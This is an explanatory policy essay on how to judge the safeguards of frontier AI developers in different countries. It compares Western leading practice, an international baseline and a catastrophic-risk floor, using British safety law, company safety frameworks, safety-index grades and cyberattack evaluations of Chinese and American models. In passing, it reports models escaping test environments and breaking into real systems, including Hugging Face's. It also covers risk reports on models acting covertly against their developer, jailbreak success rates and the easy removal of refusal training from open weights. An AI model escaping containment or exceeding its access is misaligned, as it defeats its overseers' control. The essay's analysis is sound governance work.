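# Judging AI safeguards across countries: an international baseline or Western leading practice

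## What a safeguard yardstick is and why the developer's country matters

Frontier developers are companies and laboratories that build AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The leading Western ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and others work in China. Their newest models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and Western and Chinese governments worry about what else people will do with them. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model. Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse certain requests, limiting who may use it, protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, and deciding not to release it.

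Judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is harder than listing them, because it requires a yardstick, a standard that an outsider can apply. When developers are in different countries, people disagree about which yardstick to use. It could be what the leading Western developers do, a set of expectations that several countries including China accept, or a bare minimum that deals only with catastrophe.

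### Why safeguards need a benchmark

In most industries, one would start from the risk itself. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a risk as a likelihood together with an effect. One of its examples is the yearly chance that a worker in Great Britain has a fatal accident, which is below one in 100,000. Officials can produce this figure because accidents happen every year and they count them, but nobody can count AI catastrophes in this way. To estimate the chance that a particular model leads to one, an analyst has to multiply guesses about how many people would try to cause it, how much the model would help them and how well defenders would cope. Tests provide some evidence about how much the model helps, but very little about the other two. Two careful analysts could produce estimates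 that differ by a factor of a thousand, and a developer with a launch date has a reason to prefer the lower one.

British safety law can reach decisions without a reliable number. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase that the Court of Appeal explained in 1949 in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble a precaution would take, and may leave the precaution out only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The law may therefore still require a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents. According to HSE, £1 million is clearly far too much to spend to spare five employees bruised knees, but clearly not too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

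Inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice rather than work through the full calculation. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as the standards that the regulator has judged to satisfy the law in a particular kind of case. These standards can come from official codes, bodies such as ISO, trade associations, or well-defined unwritten custom. HSE decides what counts through discussion with employers, unions and specialists. A company must then do at least that much, or show that its own method controls the risk equally well.

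Good practice in this sense is different from best practice, which usually means a standard above the legal minimum. HSE lists as a fallacy the belief that a high standard becomes obligatory because a few employers have adopted it. Those employers may want to be the best at what they do, or may have made an agreement with their staff. Inspectors should not enforce the practice until the regulator has evaluated and recognised it, and a company may drop back from its own higher standard to the recognised one. The same reasoning is an objection to holding every AI developer to what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do, because the fact that three companies take a precaution does not show that a fourth is negligent without it.

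The same guidance offers little support to a developer that stops at the minimum, though. If one event could hurt many people and existing good practice does not fully cover the situation, HSE may require more measures. It also gives sound engineering and operating practice more weight than arguments about the probability of failure. When a new technology has no established practice, a company follows whatever practice does apply, then asks what more it could do, and the presumption is that it will do it. Frontier AI is new, and people worry about it because it might harm many people at once, so on this reasoning a developer could not defend a missing safeguard by saying that disaster is improbable.

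The regulator's role does not carry over to AI developers in different countries. HSE can recognise good practice because one legal system backs it, but no institution has that authority over both a laboratory in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco. Each yardstick below is in effect a proposal for filling this gap.

### Leading practice, international baseline and catastrophic-risk floor

Leading practice, the AI counterpart of best practice, means the safeguards of the developers that do the most, at present mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much of it appears in their safety frameworks, documents in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

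An international baseline is a set of expectations that developers or governments in several countries, including China, have accepted. The Seoul commitments, voluntary promises that developers made at a summit in 2024, are one candidate.

A catastrophic-risk floor is a minimum that covers only harms on the scale of mass casualties, the collapse of critical systems or loss of human control over AI. It leaves out privacy, bias, illegal content and most of what ordinary AI regulation deals with.

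These ideas overlap. Leading practice is defined by what some companies do, a baseline by who has agreed to it, and a floor by what it covers. If China and the United States both accepted a floor, it would also be an international baseline, though a narrow one.

The verdict on a company can depend on the yardstick. A developer might test every model for help with mass-casualty weapons and withhold any model that provides it, but publish no safety framework and admit no outside testers. That developer would meet a catastrophic-risk floor that requires only this testing and withholding. It would fall well short of leading practice, and it would also fail a baseline that requires a published framework, even though not publishing one makes its models no more dangerous. A failing mark may therefore reflect a lack of openness or paperwork more than danger, which matters when an outside body grades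 a foreign company.

### What changes at a border

Harm from AI crosses borders easily, so the British, American and Chinese governments each have an interest in the safeguards of companies they do not regulate. In July 2026 British and American government testers measured how far Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, could get in attacking a corporate network. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

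Laws are harder to enforce across borders. A British inspector can enter a British plant but has no such power over a developer in Beijing, which answers first to Chinese authorities.

Developers' resources also differ between countries, partly because of deliberate American policy. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes a US Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. People familiar with the companies told reporters that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, the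 training of one model on the answers of a stronger one.

British practice suggests that scarcity excuses weaker safeguards only up to a point. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for hazardous installations, does not allow significantly lower cost as a reason for accepting a less protective option. The computing for some tests also costs very little. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts one long run of a simulated network attack at about $46 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Building such a test takes scarce experts, and guarding weights against a foreign intelligence service could cost a great deal more. A developer short of chips may reasonably skip the most expensive parts of leading practice, but the shortage is a poor excuse for running no tests.

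Language also makes comparison harder. Alibaba reports that its Qwen3 models handle 119 languages. A model that refuses a request in English may not refuse it in Chinese or Swahili, so test results depend on which languages the tester tried. Safety documents also have few readers outside the language they are written in.

Trust in the tester also matters. The American tester of Chinese models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the same Commerce Department that wrote the November chip rule. The Decoder, a technology news site, said that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and noted that its figures showed Chinese models falling further behind while those of the private firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap. This is a reason to treat CAISI's trend lines with care, but hardly a reason to dismiss its results. CAISI and Britain's AISI separately found that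 GLM-5.2 matched the same American model, Claude Opus 4.6, on cyberattack skills. Someone in Beijing might object that Britain is an American ally, and no Western laboratory's result can fully resolve that objection.

### The Chinese developers

Five companies matter most here. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) profiled four of them. Alibaba, a technology giant with its own cloud business, makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and became famous in January 2025 with a cheap reasoning model, R1. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University, took money from large technology companies and state bodies, and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, has Alibaba and Tencent among its backers. The fifth company, MiniMax, is a fast-growing startup of the same generation as Z.ai and Moonshot.

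All four profiled companies have released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot later withdraw these models or enforce limits on their use. Meinhardt and colleagues found several motives for open release, including earning researchers credibility abroad and building a large body of users whom the company can steer towards paid services. The Chinese government has also favoured open technology since at least its 2017 AI plan. Chip controls played a part too. DW, the German broadcaster, describes Chinese firms turning to open, "good enough" models when they could not buy the best hardware. The strategy has worked, in that models outsiders had adapted from Chinese originals made up 63% of new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in September 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that official support could end quickly after a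 serious accident.

These companies differ in what they publish about safety. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 had a section on safety evaluations, and DeepSeek added a 12-page safety report to the peer-reviewed paper on R1. The reports on Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 focused on performance.

Estimates of how far the Chinese models trail the best American ones depend on the measure and the month. In September 2026 ABC News reported that Kimi K3 had ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth two months later, after a run of American releases. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. In late November Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) forecast a possible lag of up to nine months.

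Measurements in months are steadier. The research group Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be level overall with an American model from the previous December. Four to eight months is a fair working estimate of the lag for autumn 2026, though the chip rule may lengthen it.

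A lag of that size does not settle whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. It delays a dangerous capability by some months, and the capability may then arrive in a form that no one can withdraw. AISI treats the delay as time for defenders to prepare. It found that the gap in cyberattack skills had shrunk to between four and seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that this does not predict when open models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

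### The example release

We can compare the yardsticks using an invented case. A Chinese developer has finished training a model and is about to publish its weights. The model may give real help with cyberattacks. The developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, and nobody yet knows how much damage it could do to a well-defended company.

Kimi K3 came close to this in July 2026. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. The testers ran the model on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser,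 it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it initial access.

People could disagree about what those numbers mean, because the simulated network had no active defenders and stronger American models were already on sale. But the public versions of the American models have safeguards that their developers control, and the testers had to switch these off to measure full ability. With open weights, monitoring and bans on abusive users cannot cover every copy, and AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo refusal training easily. The developer of a closed model can release it, watch what happens and tighten the limits, whereas the developer in the example release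 can apply most safeguards only before publication.

Four questions show what a yardstick would change in that case:

1. **Must the developer test?** A general duty to manage risk might leave it free to skip the simulated attack altogether. The answer also has to cover what kind of test counts, since a model that politely declines a question in a chat window may still carry out an attack when someone sets it up as an agent.
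2. **What result would stop the release?** This calls for a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. One success in ten attempts could be alarming or acceptable, and without a threshold the developer decides which after seeing the result.
3. **Who checks?** The developer may mark its own work, or an independent laboratory or a government may repeat the test. A rival state will want some form of verification, a way for outsiders to confirm that a promised safeguard exists and works, and the developer will want to keep its secrets.
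4. **Who accepted the rule?** British employers are subject to an Act of Parliament and take part in the discussions that settle good practice. The developer in the example may never have agreed to a rule that companies in California wrote for themselves, and its own government may have no wish to enforce it.

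## The practice of leading Western developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, and each also takes precautions that its framework does not require. Leading practice includes both what the companies have promised in these frameworks and what they do when a dangerous model is nearly ready to sell, as shown by recent releases.

### Anthropic's framework, step by step

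Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The latest, version 3.4 (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

Anthropic's staff and outside groups first test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and the company publishes the results in a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy does not name the tests. Anthropic stopped fixing them in advance in 2024 because the most accurate ones changed too quickly for its board to approve beforehand. It now bases its argument on the best evidence available at the time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, spends more than 60 pages on the danger that the company's own models might act against it. The argument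 is a series of claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. In a section on limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that those abilities may be stronger than it believes.

Anthropic compares the evidence with four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist. The other two are for AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and for AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

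For each threshold, the policy lists safeguards in two columns. The first contains Anthropic's own plans. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include automatic filters on requests and answers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security controls on the weights. The second column contains what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. For the same threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights.

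The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members have no financial stake in the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the decision.

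The policy's written requirements are weakest on outside review. It requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the research-automation threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. Otherwise, Anthropic must arrange an outside review, public or private, only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. A model's ability to help a science graduate build a biological weapon does not by itself require a review. In practice, Anthropic has gone further than the policy requires. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company has given outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, "employee-like access" to its models.

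None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks, although they were the reason for Anthropic's most conspicuous act of restraint. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. Mythos also wrote working attacks for them, sometimes for less than $50 a run, and the index lists it among the systems that developers judged too dangerous to release without robust restrictions. In June, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, to the public, and the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days. Someone who judged a Chinese developer by the text of Anthropic's policy alone would miss the precaution most relevant to the example release.

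### OpenAI's Astra and Google DeepMind's framework

OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards are enough, but the company's leadership can overrule it.

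OpenAI first applied the Critical level in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI slowed Astra's development, expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Meanwhile, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company also introduced new monitoring, which had a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

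On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without human direction. Two days later, OpenAI released it to the public with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers received the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work.

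The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, but only 27 days passed between the first public warning and the release, and OpenAI itself judged whether the new protections were good enough. OpenAI later embedded outside assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections at each stage of a model's life: sealed test environments during research, close monitoring when staff use the model, and defences against misuse after public release.

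Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure, with thresholds called critical capability levels. The Future of Life Institute credits a recent update with extending the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. The institute also found it unclear which body within Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

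### How outsiders grade the leaders

For the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, gave each company letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. They graded against an absolute standard and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the domains, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

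| Company | Home | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D |
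| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | not graded |

The largest gap between consecutive scores in this table is between Google DeepMind and Meta, another American company. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both scored higher than xAI and Mistral. "Western practice" is therefore a misleading name for this standard, which is based on what three companies do and which most of their Western competitors would also fail.

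The scores measure disclosure as well as safety. The institute relied mainly on public documents and a survey. Only five companies returned the survey, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company among them. The institute could not check the companies' claims, and it did not grade how well they protect their model weights because companies rarely disclose this. Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear in the Index. The evidence stops two months before the Astra episode, so the scores are a poor guide to what the leaders were doing by December.

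SaferAI, a nonprofit whose indicators the Index uses for safety frameworks, assessed only the documents. Its *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52 percent. Most frameworks did not quantify how much risk the company would tolerate or specify a capability level at which it would pause development. Six months later, the Index's reviewers similarly found that the updated frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

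Both exercises measure the leading developers against an ideal, and neither shows that a better framework has prevented more harm. But they show that a developer could match the best company in the world and still fall well short of what independent specialists consider adequate.

### The case for one standard everywhere

The main argument for using leading practice anyway is that a model's danger does not depend on where its developer trained it. If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer the same harm whether the model came from Hangzhou or San Francisco. A lower standard for Chinese developers would need another justification, such as cost or consent, and the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to a lower standard.

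Companies have also shown that leading practice is possible by following it and staying in business. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded when their tests could not rule out that new models might help people make biological weapons. Each reported stronger security, controls on access and real-time monitoring. Astra is a similar example for cyberattacks. A competitor can therefore hardly claim that such precautions are impossible for a commercial developer. It can still claim that they are too burdensome, and a 20 percent computing overhead is a serious problem for a company that American export controls have left short of chips.

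*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how good practice might spread without any law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he reports the same effect, to a lesser extent, with customers and the media. This is an interested party's account, and the mechanism depends on rivals competing for the same staff and customers. A Chinese company that recruits mostly at home would face much less of this pressure.

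Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year before. That fits Amodei's account, although companies had also promised such documents at the Seoul summit. By the following summer, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at the Chinese companies in its Index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

However, most of the evidence that these safeguards are feasible comes from closed models, and filters, monitoring and vetted access do not apply to the open weights that Chinese developers publish. To adopt these safeguards in full, those developers would have to stop publishing weights. For a company whose business depends on open release, that is a far bigger demand than adding a filter.

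Feasible safeguards are not always effective. Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers with ten attempts could get past models' safeguards about half the time. CyberScoop reports that during one summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments and in some cases broke into real systems. A developer in Beijing could reasonably ask why these companies' practices should be the standard. The best answer is that their safeguards probably reduce the risk without removing it, and that no other group of companies has published more effective ones.

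### A target that moves

Leading practice is not fixed, because the companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In that time it redefined its threshold for automated research twice and revised its threshold for new biological weapons once. OpenAI's framework was under revision from August. A foreign developer that began copying the leading companies in January would have been working from outdated documents by the summer.

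The biggest change was to Anthropic's commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), explains that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready when a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

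Anthropic defends this as the answer to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops and careless ones do not, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On that account, the older promise was weaker than it sounded. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

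OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some of the companies now make restraint depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

Anthropic's reasoning may be sound as corporate strategy, but it makes leading Western practice a partly circular standard. The leaders say that how far they go depends on their competitors, which may soon include Chinese companies. If those companies are careless, the leaders have a reason to do less, and the standard for judging the Chinese companies drops, though their failures should not make it easier to meet.

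The leaders have also done more than their documents require. Anthropic delayed the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks from November 2026, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that no safety incident prompted the delay. CyberScoop reports that the company has also held back the general release of new models until its misuse filters improve. So leading practice in December was stricter in some ways than Anthropic's July policy, but only because the company chose to go further.

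Comparing a Chinese model with what the leaders did when their own models were equally capable would solve part of this problem. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on cyberattack skills. Anthropic published a report in February 2026 on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so one could ask Z.ai for an equivalent report. This standard is fairer to a company that trails by several months, and it would not change if the leaders later weakened their safeguards. But it would be too lenient if the Chinese model is open and a safeguard on the Western model depended on keeping that model closed. In that case the Chinese developer needs other protections or stronger evidence that its model is harmless.

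### How leading practice enters European law

GovAI points out that company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The AI Act matters most here because it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based.

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The tests must reflect the "state of the art", which the Act does not define.

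The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Under its safety and security chapter, developers adopt a state-of-the-art safety framework, in which they define levels of risk, test for them and decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These are essentially the steps in Anthropic's policy. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and others have to show this another way.

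Because the state of the art changes, a safeguard that leading developers adopt this year can become one that a European regulator expects of everyone next year. Chinese developers would then have to meet a standard that American companies had largely set, though a public law would impose it rather than a private ranking. But if the leaders abandon a practice, other developers will find it easier to argue that the state of the art no longer includes it.

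These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act covers a Chinese company if it sells Europeans access to a model or offers them the weights to download. Releasing a model openly exempts the company from some duties, but not from those on systemic risk. The Act could still fail to stop a dangerous model. A company with few chips might train a capable model using less computing than the level at which the law presumes systemic risk, and the Commission itself would then have to designate the model. Fines are also a weak deterrent for a company with little European revenue, and an order to withdraw an open-weight model would come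 too late.

### The example release under this yardstick

Leading practice would clearly require the Chinese developer to test its model for cyberattack ability before publishing the weights. The testers would have to let the model work as an agent with proper tools. They would also have to remove its refusal training, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to do the same. OpenAI set a precedent before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and cyberattacks, and published the weights after finding that this version stayed below the High threshold.

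It is harder to say what result should stop the release. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold that the developer could adopt. A model like Kimi K3, which rarely completed an attack even on an undefended network, would fall below OpenAI's Critical level. It might reach High, where OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, though specialists could disagree about whether it does. If it does, the developer would have difficulty meeting that requirement, because once everyone has the weights it cannot limit the most dangerous features to a small group of testers, as OpenAI did with Astra.

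Removing harmful material from the training data is one safeguard that remains after a model's weights are released. Bengio and colleagues consider the method promising against complex harms such as weapons development. It is less suited to preventing cyberattacks, because the coding skill that makes a model useful to attackers is also what customers pay for. A developer whose model reached High would probably have to keep it on its own servers, at least until defenders had time to prepare. This is the strictest limit that leading practice implies in this case, and it follows more from OpenAI's deployment rule than from anything leading developers have written about open weights.

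Leading practice for outside checks is now moving toward independent assessors working inside the company. Most of the assessors Anthropic and OpenAI use are American. A Chinese developer may not want them in its offices, and its government may not allow them there. The developer could instead hire a Chinese laboratory on similar terms, with access to the full model and the right to publish its findings. That would meet the substance of the practice if the laboratory were actually free to publish results that embarrassed the company.

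The developer has not accepted any of this, and it could use the leading developers' own reasoning against them by arguing that stronger American models are already on sale, so one more model adds little to the danger. Anthropic's policy leaves room for this kind of argument, but it also requires the company to publish a comparison with its competitors' models and safeguards, and to get approval from its board and the trust. The Chinese developer would have to do the same, and the American models' adjustable filters would count against the Chinese developer in the comparison.

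## Whether a Western benchmark carries Western values or serves rivalry with China

A Chinese developer may reject leading practice simply because it is Western. That objection can mean that the standard contains Western political values, so a company can fail it without being dangerous. It can also mean that Western companies and researchers wrote the standard and left everyone else out. Or the developer may object to how American politicians use the results, such as to justify bans and export controls or to urge American companies to race ahead.

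The objection that a Western benchmark carries Western values needs different evidence from the objection that it serves rivalry with China, though people often confuse the two. A test written entirely in California could still measure danger accurately, and someone could still cite an international panel's test in a speech calling for sanctions.

### Values and the Index's domains

The Future of Life Institute takes a mild version of the values objection seriously. It gave the reviewers of its AI Safety Index a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not rely on assumptions from the United States and Europe, where companies are expected to govern themselves and publish what they do. Chinese companies answer to laws, official standards and even drafts of future rules, and the institute suggests that this may partly explain why they make so few voluntary safety promises. A critic could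 go further and say that publishing a safety framework is just how companies are expected to show they are careful under one political system.

The Index's grades allow a rough test of whether Western political values explain the Chinese companies' low scores, because its 37 indicators cover other subjects as well as catastrophic risk. If those values were the explanation, one would expect the Chinese companies to score worst on subjects such as privacy, whistleblowing and public messaging, and better on catastrophic risk.

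| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | F | F | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | D- | D- | F | D | F |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C- | C- | D- | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | D | D | D- | D | D- |

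The 14 indicators under risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety deal almost entirely with catastrophic risk. They include tests for dangerous capabilities, trials that check whether a model helps people do harmful things, outside review of those tests, and plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

The other 23 indicators are more mixed. Under current harms, the institute looks at general safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy and military use. Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing. Information sharing covers public policy positions and whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives a model. A few of the 23 concern catastrophe, such as whether a company reports serious incidents to governments and whether it stops users from removing safeguards through further training. Others are obviously Western in origin.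 A company earns credit for reporting to a G7 process and for signing the EU's Code of Practice, and China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU.

The grades do not fit the objection that the Index carries Western values. Chinese companies' best grades are for current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C-, higher than Meta, xAI or Mistral. In the three catastrophic-risk domains, no Chinese company got more than a D-. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would score lower if the Index covered only those domains. xAI trails both companies overall but has higher grades than either for risk assessment and safety frameworks.

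Some of the indicators that depend most on values have also hurt Western companies. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", for example.

The catastrophic-risk domains do contain a different kind of preference, though. The institute advises all three of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to move beyond "passive deference to regulation", and says that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity". An official in Beijing could fairly call this a Western preference for corporate initiative over state direction. It may also be a sensible safety requirement, depending on what the state asks companies to do.

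### What an F in risk assessment shows

The reviewers' evidence on dangerous capabilities makes the F grades easier to interpret. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the Future of Life Institute listed probing by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, virology tasks, and an exercise in evading DNA order screening. For DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, the entries on biological and cyber risk read "Not Mentioned".

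Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The institute did not count this as risk assessment. Anthropic used the same benchmark to help judge how much Opus 4.7 would help attackers. Z.ai published a relevant measurement, but it presented the score as an achievement and drew no public conclusion about danger.

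An F therefore shows that a company has published almost no analysis of catastrophic risk. Its models may be no more dangerous than others, and its staff may have tested them.

Mistral is French, so neither Chinese law nor Chinese custom can explain its F. But Mistral may have received that grade because it did little, while a Chinese company with the same grade may have done work that only its regulator has seen. Chinese rules require companies to file details of their algorithms and carry out security assessments before launching a service, and an index that relies on public documents could miss much of this.

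The private filings might raise a company's grade for current harms, but they would probably not change its grade for catastrophic risk much. According to the institute's summary, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addressed frontier AI risks or set out how to assess them. A company could complete all the filings without testing whether its model helps to build a biological weapon. Deferring to the regulator is a weak safety strategy if the regulator has not asked about that risk. The institute also says that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect the regulatory environment they work in, so the reviewers did not ignore Chinese regulation.

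A Chinese company may still have briefed a security ministry in private. That could reduce the danger, but a government in London or Jakarta would have no way to confirm it.

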